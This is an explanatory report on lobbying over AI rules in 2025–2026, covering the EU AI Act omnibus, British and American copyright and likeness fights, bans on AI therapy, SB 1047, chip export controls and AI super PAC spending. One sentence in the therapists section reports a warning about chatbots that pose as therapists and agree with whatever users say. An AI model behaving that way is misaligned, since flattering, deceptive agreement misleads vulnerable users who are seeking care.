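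The exemption for machinery was a late addition. The title of the Commission's proposal, reproduced in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), lists only the AI Act and the EU's aviation safety law as laws to amend, but the final law also amends the Machinery Regulation. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by KAN, a German body that works on workplace safety standards, says the change was presented at short notice and was contentious for a long time.

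Talks stalled at the end of April 2026. Hours before the final round, the heads of Airbus, ASML, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens published an open letter opposing overlapping rules for industrial AI, heise online reported. Negotiators reached a deal overnight on May 6–7. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal May 2026* (2026) attributes the machinery exemption to lobbying by Germany, Siemens and ASML, and reports that Chancellor Friedrich Merz pushed for it personally. A wiki is weak evidence of what happened in private talks, but if this account is right, Merz's support probably mattered more than the letter.

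The Parliament approved the deal in June, and the Council followed on June 29, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*. The law took effect on July 27, six days before the high-risk rules would have started to apply. The table compares each group's requests with the text of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

| Group | Request | Result |
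|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the July 2025 letter | Two-year pause for high-risk systems | 16 months for listed uses, 12 months for AI in products |
| Signatories of the July 2025 letter | Two-year pause for general-purpose models | No pause |
| Machinery makers | AI rules in machinery law only | Granted, with new requirements due by August 2028 |
| Medical-device makers | An end to overlap with medical-device law | No exemption, but the Commission can remove duplicate duties |
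| Siemens and SAP | Revision of the AI Act and relief from the Data Act | Limited changes to the AI Act, none to the Data Act |

The delay helps manufacturers even after the rules start. If a company sells one unit of a high-risk product before then, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the rules, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A scanner that reaches the market in July 2028 could stay on sale for years under the old rules.

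Medical-device makers did less well than machinery makers, whose exemption is in the law itself, and DIGITALEUROPE called the result a missed opportunity. Device makers may still get some of what they wanted, but they have to wait for the Commission, which must specify by August 2027 which of the AI Act's duties it will limit because a product law already gives equal protection. Companies can also use a single quality management system for both the AI Act and the product law.

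The law also narrows the definition of a safety component, which helps determine whether AI in a product is high-risk. AI that only improves performance, efficiency or convenience doesn't serve a safety function. A component still counts if its failure would endanger people, so a manufacturer can't exempt a brake controller by calling it a convenience. In a smaller concession, deployers must now support their staff in learning about AI but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge.

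Workers' advocates think the machinery exemption went too far. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker and keeps no record that would explain why. They object that machinery now has no binding AI safeguards until the Commission writes them, which could take until August 2028. The omnibus delayed the rules for other products to the same date, so the exemption isn't the main cause of that gap. The greater danger is that the Commission misses its deadline, because the AI Act's rules would then apply directly to lifts but not to forklifts.

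Many businesses were still unhappy. In *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, Stan (2026) cites Politico's interviews with 17 companies, consultancies and trade bodies about the EU's wider effort to cut regulation. Several found it slow and complicated, and a representative of the employers' group BusinessEurope complained that it was "drowning in the inertia" of working-level talks. In the legal commentary *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the changes to the AI Act are more cosmetic than real and mainly bought time. That seems right for banks and employers, whose duties under the Act are mostly unchanged but delayed, though it understates what machinery makers gained.

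### Were manufacturers speaking for themselves?

Manufacturers may have been protecting their own interests. Or they may have lent respectability to a case that mainly benefited large technology companies, since politicians find it easier to give way to Airbus and Siemens than to Google and Meta.

The open letters give the second reading some support. A sugar producer or an airline gains little from lighter rules for AI models and may lose from them, because the rules oblige model makers to provide information that their customers need. American hospitals have asked for more duties on AI vendors. Yet the signatories of both the 2023 and 2025 letters opposed duties on model makers or sought to postpone them. People who invest in AI or build it played a large part in both letters. Zu Fürstenberg, who helped to start the first, signed the second for the EU AI Champions Initiative, which the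 venture capital firm General Catalyst leads. Twenty of the 58 signatories in 2025 had also signed in 2023.

Some signatories, such as Mercedes-Benz and Airbus, had little to gain for their own products from a delay to the high-risk rules, because cars and aircraft were already in Section B. Others had a clear stake, including BNP Paribas and Axa, which work in industries where the Act classes some uses of AI as high-risk, and Philips, which makes medical devices. A manufacturer might also sincerely fear that strict rules would keep the best models out of Europe. In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, threatened to leave the EU if the company couldn't comply, though he later backed down. Signing a letter takes an executive almost no effort, so a signature is poor evidence that the company cared about every demand in it.

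Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026) traces the omnibus proposals to requests from large technology companies. A match between a request and a proposal doesn't show that the request caused the proposal, especially when several industries had asked for the same thing. The analysis dates from January 2026, before the machinery exemption became part of the deal.

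Self-interest better explains what manufacturers lobbied for after the letters. The machinery exemption does little for a company that sells chatbots, and DIGITALEUROPE kept asking for substantive changes to the rules after the Commission had proposed a delay. Busch's refusal to join Alphabet and Meta also suggests that Siemens had its own aims. If manufacturers were mainly a front for AI developers, they had little success, because the omnibus postponed high-risk duties for much of European industry but left the duties on general-purpose models in place.

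## Which industries and professions have asked for restrictions on AI?

Copyright owners are the clearest case of businesses lobbying for AI rules. Publishers, record labels and film studios want developers to ask permission and pay before training models on their work, and performers want control over AI copies of their voices and faces. Therapists, doctors, truck drivers, actors and writers have also asked for limits, mostly on AI in their own fields. Most of these groups have won something, though usually less than they asked for.

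### What rights holders want

Training a large model requires copying an enormous number of works, often by downloading them from the web. Rights holders want developers to get permission first, pay, and disclose which works they used. They want disclosure because a novelist who can't find out whether a developer copied her books can't sue or negotiate a fee. Copyright doesn't cover a person's voice or face, so performers ask for a separate right over "digital replicas", which are realistic AI copies of real people.

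Developers answer that a model learns from works without keeping them. Google told the British government that its models store "learned relationships" between pieces of text, according to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This fairly describes most of what a model retains, but models can memorise some works, and a Munich court found that an OpenAI model had memorised song lyrics. Google's point also does not settle whether a developer needs a licence for the copies it makes during training.

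Technology companies' other main argument is that countries compete for AI investment. OpenAI told the British government that it could invest in the United States because exceptions in American copyright law protect AI development. The most important exception is fair use, which allows some copying without permission. American courts haven't settled how far fair use covers training, and the UK government reports that more than 70 copyright cases involving AI have begun in the United States. Technology companies accept the principle of disclosure but want high-level, industry-led commitments, while creative businesses want binding standards.

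### Britain's consultation

British law generally requires a licence to copy copyrighted works for commercial AI training. In December 2024 the government proposed an exception for "data mining", the automated analysis of large amounts of material. It would let developers train on any work they could lawfully access, unless its owner had opted out in a form that software can read. The government said it preferred this to three other options and took comments until February 25, 2025.

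The UK government's consultation on copyright and AI received 11,520 responses. *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025) gave results only for the roughly 10,100 submitted through the online survey. The 2026 report added the preferences of people who had replied by email, so two sets of figures are in circulation.

| Option | Online survey only | With emails |
|---|---|---|
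| Require a licence in all cases | 88% | 81% |
| Leave the law as it is | 7% | 10% |
| Exception with an opt-out (the government's preference) | 3% | 3% |
| Broad exception with no opt-out | 0.5% | Very few |

Most responses came from creators and creative businesses, and more than 3,000 followed templates that interested organisations had handed out, so these figures don't measure public opinion. Most respondents from the technology sector favoured one of the two exceptions.

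Many of the 81% mainly wanted disclosure rules that would help them enforce the rights they already had, rather than much stricter copyright. The option they chose, requiring a licence in all cases, would have left the law largely as it was because the existing exceptions are narrow.

Few creators' groups or developers supported the opt-out, but they objected for opposite reasons. Creators' groups expected that few copyright owners would manage to opt out. A photographer's pictures may appear on hundreds of websites she doesn't control, and the Creators' Rights Alliance called opting out "impossible" for large volumes of work. Developers would then get most works for free, and anyone selling licences would have to compete with those free works. Several developers predicted that so many owners would opt out that the exception would be useless, and they asked for one with no opt-out. The government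 concluded that it couldn't forecast how many works would remain available.

Companies that only use AI said little, although restrictions could have hurt them. Some rights holders wanted models trained abroad to comply with British copyright law before being offered in Britain. The UK government warns that developers might respond by withholding models, delaying them or removing features, which would affect businesses of every size. The BioIndustry Association did complain that its members, three-quarters of them small or medium-sized, have trouble getting datasets to use with AI. But the government acknowledges that the AI users who replied may not represent all the sectors that use the technology. If more AI users had replied, rights holders would probably have faced stronger opposition from other businesses.

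### The fight in the House of Lords

Before the government had finished reading the replies, supporters of the creative industries tried to amend the Data (Use and Access) Bill, a bill on data protection and digital identity that was already before Parliament. Beeban Kidron, an independent member of the House of Lords and a former film producer, led the attempt, which would have required developers to disclose what they trained on.

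The unelected House of Lords voted for the duty, but the elected House of Commons, where the government had a majority, removed it. In May 2025 the Commons objected that enforcement could cost public money. According to the PPA (2025), a publishers' association, Kidron rewrote the amendment to say that the government "may" act instead of "must". The Lords passed the new version on May 19. The Commons rejected it within days for the same reason and declined to give another (House of Lords, *Commons Disagreement with Lords Amendment with a Reason*, 2025).

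On June 2 the Lords backed disclosure again, by 242 votes to 116, according to PYMNTS's *UK Government Again Fails to Advance Data Bill in Parliament* (2025). Two days later a minister warned them that the whole bill could fall if they kept insisting. Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025) records the minister listing what would be lost, including new offences for intimate deepfakes and a process to preserve data for bereaved parents. This put Kidron's supporters in a difficult position, since they did not object to most of the bill.

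The bill passed on June 11 without the duty, after the government lost five votes in the Lords (PYMNTS's *UK Data Bill (Finally) Passes* (2025)). It required the government to publish an economic assessment and a report on copyright and AI within nine months. Hogan Lovells' *UK Data Use and Access Bill copyright clauses finally agreed* (2025) calls these obligations "much watered down". Rights holders had the support of a large majority of the Lords who voted and of stars such as Elton John and Paul McCartney, but the government prevailed because it controlled the Commons.

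### What the British government decided

When the report came out on March 18, 2026, the government no longer preferred the opt-out. It had already admitted that naming a preference was a mistake, according to Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal* (2026). But it declined to impose a disclosure duty, apply British copyright law to training abroad or intervene in the licensing market. It promised to gather more evidence, work with industry on good practice in disclosure and explore a new right over digital replicas. It also did not rule out a narrower exception, perhaps for scientific research.

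Squire Patton Boggs' *A year on from UK government consultation on copyright and artificial intelligence* (2026) credits a "well-coordinated campaign" by rights holders with turning the government against its own proposal. The campaign surely mattered, but the government lost little by dropping an option that many developers didn't want either. It was also easier for rights holders to defend existing law than to win a disclosure duty, which needed a new law.

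The law they defended has a large gap for models trained abroad. The biggest developers told the government that they train their main models outside Britain, usually in the United States. When the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the High Court held that a model trained abroad could infringe British copyright only if it contained copies of protected works, and it found no evidence that Stability's model did. Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026 (Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*). If the ruling stands, large developers can avoid the licence requirement by training abroad, while a small British company that can't afford to do so has to comply.

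Progress since March has been slow. Phelan asked for a legal duty to disclose training data in *Protect creators' rights*, a petition to Parliament with more than 10,000 signatures. The government replied in August that it would look at best practice. On October 13 Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the parliamentary committee on culture, asked in a letter (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026) which minister was now responsible for the subject and when a consultation on digital replicas, which had been due that summer, would begin.

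### The American bills

In the United States, rights holders have come closest to winning a federal law on the use of people's likenesses, an issue on which they have far more allies than on copyright. The NO FAKES Act would give everyone a federal right to control digital replicas of their voice and appearance. It would also make people and companies liable for producing or distributing replicas without permission (Donaldson, *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*, 2026). Online platforms would have to remove unlicensed replicas, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026).

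| Bill | Main effect | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NO FAKES Act (2026 version) | A right over digital replicas of one's voice and likeness | Passed committee unanimously in June 2026; blocked on the Senate floor on September 30 |
| TRAIN Act | Copyright owners could demand a developer's training records | Introduced, not passed |
| Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act (2024) | Developers would list copyrighted training works before releasing a model | Lapsed without a vote |

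Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026) reports that the bill has been through four versions in about three years and that the latest has new supporters in media and technology. RIAA's *Senate & House Reintroduce Bill to Combat AI Deepfakes* (2026), a statement by the record labels' association, lists AI developers, unions and child safety groups among its supporters. Developers can probably accept the bill because it covers what their systems produce and does not regulate training. The TRAIN Act and the disclosure bill would help copyright owners find out whom to sue.

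Musicians lobbied for the NO FAKES Act in person. The Recording Academy, which runs the Grammys, gave awards to two of the bill's lead sponsors in 2026. The next day, its leaders and several Grammy winners and nominees met 40 members of Congress (Recording Academy, *NO FAKES Act Passes Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026).

None of this was enough to pass the bill when its sponsors sought unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Ted Cruz, who had voted for the bill in committee, objected that it might restrict satire and other lawful speech, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). His concern has some basis, since a platform facing liability may remove a parody to be safe. The objection blocked only the shortcut, so the Senate could still hold an ordinary vote.

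States have moved faster than the federal government. Tennessee, home of the country music industry, passed a law against unauthorised AI copies of people's voices in 2024. California then passed two laws, one on replicas of dead performers and one limiting contracts that let a studio replace a living performer's work with a replica.

### Why rights holders organised so well

Rights holders were better placed to lobby than most businesses affected by AI. Universal, Sony and Warner dominate recorded music, and a handful of companies own most of the valuable films and bestselling books, so each has enough at stake to pay for its own lobbying. Rights holders also had trade associations with lawyers, lobbyists and decades of experience fighting piracy, so they didn't need to build an organisation when AI arrived.

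Copyright also let rights holders sue developers while lobbying for new laws, and the threat of damages gave developers a reason to negotiate. Their losses are fairly easy to price too. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated books, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. A publisher can multiply a figure like that by the number of works in its catalogue to decide how much to spend on lawyers. By contrast, someone wrongly rejected by a hiring algorithm may never learn of it or know how much the job would have been worth.

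Thousands of individual illustrators, writers and musicians also took part, although most had little money at stake and no lobbyist. The template letters in the British consultation help to explain how, since an association wrote the argument once and each supporter needed only a few minutes to send it.

### How licensing deals divide them

Rights holders agree that developers should pay, but their ability to collect varies widely. News Corp signed a five-year deal with OpenAI in May 2024 worth more than $250 million, according to *The Wall Street Journal*, which News Corp owns. *The New York Times* had sued OpenAI a few months earlier, and in 2025 it licensed its articles to Amazon. In music, Warner settled with the AI song generator Suno in November 2025 and agreed to license it, while Universal was still suing Suno.

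These deals haven't ended the campaign for strong copyright. The *Financial Times* licensed its journalism to OpenAI in April 2024 and still told the British government that existing copyright law should stay. Companies with deals need the law at least as much as those without, because developers would have much less reason to renew a licence if they could legally take articles for free.

Rights holders are more sharply divided over who gets paid. In the British consultation, the Independent Publishers' Guild reported that 39% of its members had licensed work to AI companies or were discussing it. The Association of Independent Music, which represents small record labels, said that very few AI developers, all of them small, had approached its members. The Creators' Rights Alliance said that few deals benefited individual creators and that any payments would be very small. But in 2024 HarperCollins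 offered some authors $2,500 per book for a three-year AI licence, half of what the developer was paying.

Some respondents suggested a statutory licence or levy, under which developers could use any lawfully available work but would have to pay for it. India is considering one. Such a scheme could pay creators whom no developer would bother to negotiate with. But the UK government notes that many rights holders prefer exclusive licences, and a large record label can probably get better terms alone than it would from a common tariff. Many in the creative industries asked the government not to legislate on licensing and to concentrate on disclosure instead.

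Other companies have interests on both sides. RELX publishes scientific journals and also sells analytical software, and it thought the opt-out could work "with the right safeguards". Film studios own works that developers want, but they may also save money by using AI in production. A studio can therefore side with actors against developers over copyright and still oppose the same actors in labor negotiations.

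### Therapists and doctors

In August 2025 Illinois became one of the first states to ban AI therapy. The Illinois branch of the National Association of Social Workers, whose members include many therapists, had pushed for the law. Only licensed professionals may conduct therapy there, and they may not let AI make treatment decisions or talk to patients in place of a therapist. They may still use AI for notes, scheduling and similar work. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

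The public-interest argument is strong because therapists, unlike chatbots, have professional training, can lose their licences and have legal duties when a patient is in danger. In early 2025, the American Psychological Association warned the Federal Trade Commission about chatbots that pose as therapists and tend to agree with whatever users tell them.

The law also protects therapists from a cheap competitor. Many people can't afford therapy or face long waits, and their alternative to a chatbot may be no help at all. A Dartmouth College trial published in 2025 tested a chatbot designed for treatment on 210 people with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders. Among users with depression, symptoms fell by about half on average, far more than in a group on a waiting list. Researchers monitored the conversations and could step in, so the result is weak evidence for how well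 an ordinary, unsupervised chatbot would work. But it suggests that a state could require testing and oversight without banning all therapy chatbots. Utah took an approach closer to this in 2025, when it allowed mental health chatbots but required them to disclose that they are AI and restricted what companies may do with users' data.

Doctors have mostly asked to keep the final decision about care. The California Medical Association sponsored a 2024 law under which an insurer can refuse care on medical grounds only if a doctor or another qualified professional makes the decision. Like the clinical review that hospitals want, the rule can benefit both patients and the people who treat them. Doctors have also raised concerns about the use of people's likenesses. In *Senate panel passes NO FAKES Act; AMA urges Congressional approval*, John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association,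 warns that people use AI to impersonate trusted voices and promote unproven treatments. Doctors have an interest in protecting their own reputations, but patients who follow fake medical advice could be harmed more.

### Drivers, writers and actors

The Teamsters, a union that represents many American truck drivers, asked California to require a trained human in every self-driving truck weighing more than about 10,000 pounds. The legislature passed such a bill by large margins in 2023, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying existing agencies could regulate the trucks. The legislature passed a similar bill in 2024, and Newsom vetoed that one too.

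The Teamsters' main public argument is safety. A loaded truck can weigh 80,000 pounds, and software that fails at motorway speed can kill people in other vehicles. But the requirement would also remove most of the commercial reason for driverless trucks, because a company saves little by automating a truck if it still has to pay someone to sit in it. Under the 2023 bill, the state's motor vehicle department would have reviewed the evidence after several years and recommended whether to keep the rule. The review would have covered employment as well as safety, so even trucks with an excellent safety record might still have needed a driver if too many jobs were at risk.

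Writers and actors got their main protections by going on strike. After a 148-day strike in 2023, the Writers Guild of America won a contract that bars studios from treating AI as a writer or using AI-generated text to reduce a writer's credit or pay. Studios can't force writers to use AI, but writers may choose to use it if the studio agrees. The contract doesn't ban training AI on scripts, but the union reserved the right to argue later that such training was unlawful.

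The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, struck for 118 days that year and won rules on consent and payment for digital replicas. An actor who agrees to be scanned for one film has not agreed to let the studio use the replica in a sequel. The rules protect people with little bargaining power, such as background actors who might otherwise sell a lifetime of work for one day's wages. Audiences may also benefit if human writing and acting are better, but the public-interest argument is less direct than it is for trucks or therapy.

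### Do these groups want AI governed in general?

The conditions under which these groups accept AI suggest that most of them want terms for its use in their own market, and only some want to keep it out. A record label with a profitable licence has little reason to oppose an AI song generator, even one that puts session musicians out of work. Therapists in Illinois accept AI that does their paperwork, and writers accept it when they control its use.

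The evidence is limited because governments often ask narrow questions. A consultation on copyright can't reveal what a publisher thinks about testing AI models for dangerous abilities. The publisher may have views on such testing but no reason to spend its lobbying budget on them.

Unions have supported broader rules than companies have. In 2024 the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported a California bill that would have required developers of the most powerful models to guard against catastrophic harm, an issue almost unrelated to acting. In 2025 California's labour federation sponsored a bill to limit automated firing and discipline in every industry. Governor Newsom vetoed both. Colorado's unions negotiated alongside privacy and consumer groups over the state's AI law. A union federation has members in many trades, so broad rules are closer to its usual work than to a record label's.

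Defenders of narrow protection reply that a rule can be useful even if its supporters have selfish motives. Much of the push for the NO FAKES Act comes from musicians, but the act would also cover a pensioner whose voice is cloned by a criminal to ask relatives for money. Publishers demand lists of training data for their lawsuits, and those lists could also help researchers find out whether a developer used private medical records. These groups also know their own fields well, and they keep lobbying after the public has stopped paying attention.

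That reply is partly persuasive, but a profession tends to seek restrictions that cover its own work, and the harm may occur elsewhere. The Illinois law applies to services that offer therapy. It probably doesn't cover a teenager who confides in a general-purpose chatbot, because nobody sold the chatbot as a therapist. California addressed that danger more directly in October 2025, with a law that requires companies offering companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, whether or not anyone calls the product therapy.

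## Do AI companies and their suppliers want the same rules?

AI companies and their suppliers generally want more electricity and faster permits for data centres, but they disagree about safety laws, chip exports and which politicians to support. Anthropic has backed binding rules that other developers opposed, and Nvidia has fought export limits that some of its largest customers wanted. In the 2026 elections, leaders of rival AI companies paid for opposing campaigns.

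### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill meant to stop the most powerful AI models from causing disasters. The final version covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a level that few if any models had then reached. It would have required their developers to write a safety plan, guard the models against theft, be able to shut them down, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as a biological attack with mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that caused at least $500 million of damage. From 2026 an outside auditor would have checked the developers every year, and the state's attorney general could have sued those that broke the rules.

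A developer would have stayed responsible for modified copies of its model unless someone else spent at least $10 million on the changes. This worried Meta more than most developers because Meta let anyone download its Llama models and couldn't monitor how people used them.

| Company or group | Position on the final bill | Main argument |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Congress should handle these risks, not the states |
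| Meta | Opposed | Liability would discourage companies from releasing open models |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | The bill would hurt start-ups and open-source developers |
| California Chamber of Commerce | Opposed | The bill would discourage AI development in California |
| Anthropic | Cautiously favourable | Its benefits probably outweighed its costs |
| Elon Musk, owner of xAI | Supported | Governments should regulate any technology that could endanger the public |

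Google also opposed the bill. Anthropic, the developer friendliest to it, had refused to support an earlier version and asked for amendments. In August Wiener accepted many of them, which weakened the bill. He dropped a proposed state agency and the threat of perjury charges, and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Opinion was also divided inside the companies. More than 100 current and former employees of leading developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, signed a letter asking Governor Gavin Newsom to approve the bill.

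The Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill even though it put no duties on ordinary deployers. The Chamber's members include technology companies, and other members may have feared losing access to free models. Similarly, almost no start-ups could have afforded a $100 million training run, but many built products on models that Meta gave away.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting. A bill that met these objections would have covered far more companies, including many that had complained SB 1047 went too far. Several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, had also opposed SB 1047, so it is hard to say how much the companies' lobbying contributed to the veto. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder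 law that Anthropic also endorsed, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

### Nvidia and its customers

Nvidia and companies that buy its chips disagreed over the GAIN AI Act, which the Republican senator Jim Banks proposed in 2025. The act would have required chipmakers to offer their advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The Senate included the measure in its version of that year's defence bill.

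Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic supported the proposal. The most advanced chips were scarce, so a shipment to a Chinese company could mean a longer wait for an American customer. Amazon and Microsoft also design their own AI chips and compete with Chinese cloud companies abroad. Nvidia replied that it never deprived American customers to serve the rest of the world, and that the proposal would restrict competition. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued against the proposal in Washington, and the White House opposed it. Congress left it out of the final defence bill in December 2025. President Trump then agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a powerful but older chip, to China in return for the US government receiving 25% of the revenue.

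Nvidia had therefore beaten several of its biggest customers, but only for a year. In July 2026, lawmakers added the AI Overwatch Act to the defence bill for fiscal 2027. The act, which Banks champions in the Senate, would ban some sales to China outright. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that Nvidia and its competitor AMD lobbied the administration to remove or soften the bill's chip provisions. The Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren pressed Trump to keep Huang out of the negotiations.

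Nvidia's position worsened in November, after reports that Huang had a relationship with someone suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang denies that the person is a Chinese asset. Reuters counted three chip measures that might go into the defence bill (*Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access*, 2026). On November 19, Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published details of Nvidia's and AMD's licence applications for China (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). Marketplace judged that by early December Trump might have had no choice but to bargain with Congress (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026).

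On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three export-control bills to the defence bill. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), his was the last approval the plan needed. One of the three, the Overwatch Act, would stop Nvidia from selling Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, to China for at least 18 months. Congress still has to pass the combined bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. The scandal may explain why Nvidia couldn't get the Overwatch Act removed from the bill, as it had done with the GAIN AI Act, but it can't explain how the act got into the bill in July.

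### Rival campaign money

AI companies' leaders have also funded election campaigns on opposing sides. Fortune (2025) reported that Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and a single national standard, launched in August 2025 with plans to spend $100 million on politicians in both parties. Its model was Fairshake, a cryptocurrency group that spent tens of millions of dollars in the 2024 elections to reward allies and punish critics. Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, started a few months after Leading the Future to oppose it. Each of these two networks has one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans.

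Nearly all of Leading the Future's money came from four people. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) lists $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, and $12.5 million each from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. The group said in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Citation Needed, a project by the writer Molly White, found only $80.8 million in the network's disclosures. The higher figure may include pledges, or gifts to the group's non-profit arm, Build American AI, which doesn't have to name its donors.

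Public First Action, the non-profit at the centre of the other network, said in June that it had raised more than $80 million (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)). Anthropic gave it $20 million in February and another $20 million in July. Neither gift can be used to influence the election of any candidate, according to the company's announcement of the second (Anthropic (2026)). The restriction may have little practical effect, since the group can use Anthropic's money to pay for its educational work and spend more of its other donors' money on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million directly, and much of the $3.4 million that one Public First super PAC raised between April and June came from Anthropic executives and employees, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

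Most of the spending came in the primaries, where each party chooses its candidates. The two networks spent $50.7 million on them, according to calculations from official records in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). More than 40% of that was spent on one New York Democrat, Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's RAISE Act on AI safety. The table shows some of the main races, with amounts from *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

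| Race | Candidate | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Alex Bores | About $15 million for (Public First); more than $8.1 million against (Leading the Future) | Lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Darline Graham, Republican | $4.8 million for (Leading the Future) | Lost |
| Montana 1st District | Aaron Flint, Republican | $590,000 for (Leading the Future) | Lost |
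| Florida 25th District | Jared Moskowitz, Democrat | $260,000 for (Leading the Future) | Won |
| Florida 25th District | Scott Singer, Republican | $857,000 for (Public First) | Lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Pete Ricketts, Republican | $274,000 for (Public First) | Won |

Bores's defeat was only a limited victory for Leading the Future, because the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The attack might still have succeeded if it had frightened other politicians into silence, but it also brought in money for the other side. Public First Action raised $20 million in the last ten days of June and attributed the surge to a backlash against such spending. One donor, the cryptocurrency investor Jacob Eliosoff, told Curi (2026, *AI safety money floods into political races*) that Leading the Future's early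 fundraising had prompted him to give.

Leading the Future then became cautious. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent. Its largest spending in a competitive race supported Graham, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that super PACs favouring regulation spent $44.4 million over the whole campaign, compared with $27.9 million for those on the industry's side. The pro-regulation figure includes groups that received money from teachers' unions as well as AI workers. Another tracker puts the total for both sides at $79 million rather than $72.3 million, so the amounts depend on which groups one counts.

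It is hard to tell from the results whether either side's money worked. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats in November, and the AI groups' candidates mostly did as well as their parties. Gage reports that Public First's Democrats won, including Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, while most of its Republicans lost. Leading the Future's three defeats in competitive races were all Republicans. Gage writes that Leading the Future lost every competitive race it entered, but Moskowitz, a Democrat it supported, won in Florida by only five points against a candidate with more than three times as much money from Public First. In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that more voters named other issues, such as the cost of living.

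OpenAI's staff are divided, so this isn't simply a dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic. The money for Leading the Future came from the Brockmans, not the company, and at least one OpenAI researcher gave to the pro-regulation side. According to Curi, Brockman called off a second $25 million gift partly because employees revolted. In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

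### Do large developers want rules that hurt smaller rivals?

A common explanation for why developers ask for regulation is that they want to burden their competitors. Suppose a law requires tests and audits that cost every developer $20 million a year. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $100 million would spend 20% and might have to close. If the large company makes a 10% profit on each extra sale, it would recover the cost by taking $200 million in annual sales from its rivals, a 1% increase in its revenue.

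Some evidence supports this theory. In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for a new agency to license the most capable models, and Microsoft also supported licensing, which is a well-known barrier to new companies. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy" that was harming start-ups. Andreessen Horowitz makes a similar case against regulation in general, though it has its own reason to do so because it invests in start-ups.

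Large AI developers have mostly lobbied against strict rules, which suggests that burdening small rivals isn't their main aim. Google and Microsoft tried to keep duties on general-purpose models out of the EU's AI Act, and most large developers that commented on the US AI Action Plan asked for light regulation. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 a year after asking for licences, and in 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". OpenAI and Google have also asked Congress to override state AI laws. A company that mainly wanted to burden small rivals would have reason to like fifty different sets of rules, since it could afford lawyers that they couldn't.

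The details of the bills don't fit the theory well either. SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and SB 53 reserves its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic denies wanting to hold back smaller developers, and in February it argued that transparency rules should apply only to companies that build the most powerful models (Anthropic, 2026). The bills' exemptions make little sense as a way to crush small companies, though they don't protect a fast-growing developer that may soon cross a threshold, or a start-up that depends on a larger company's free model.

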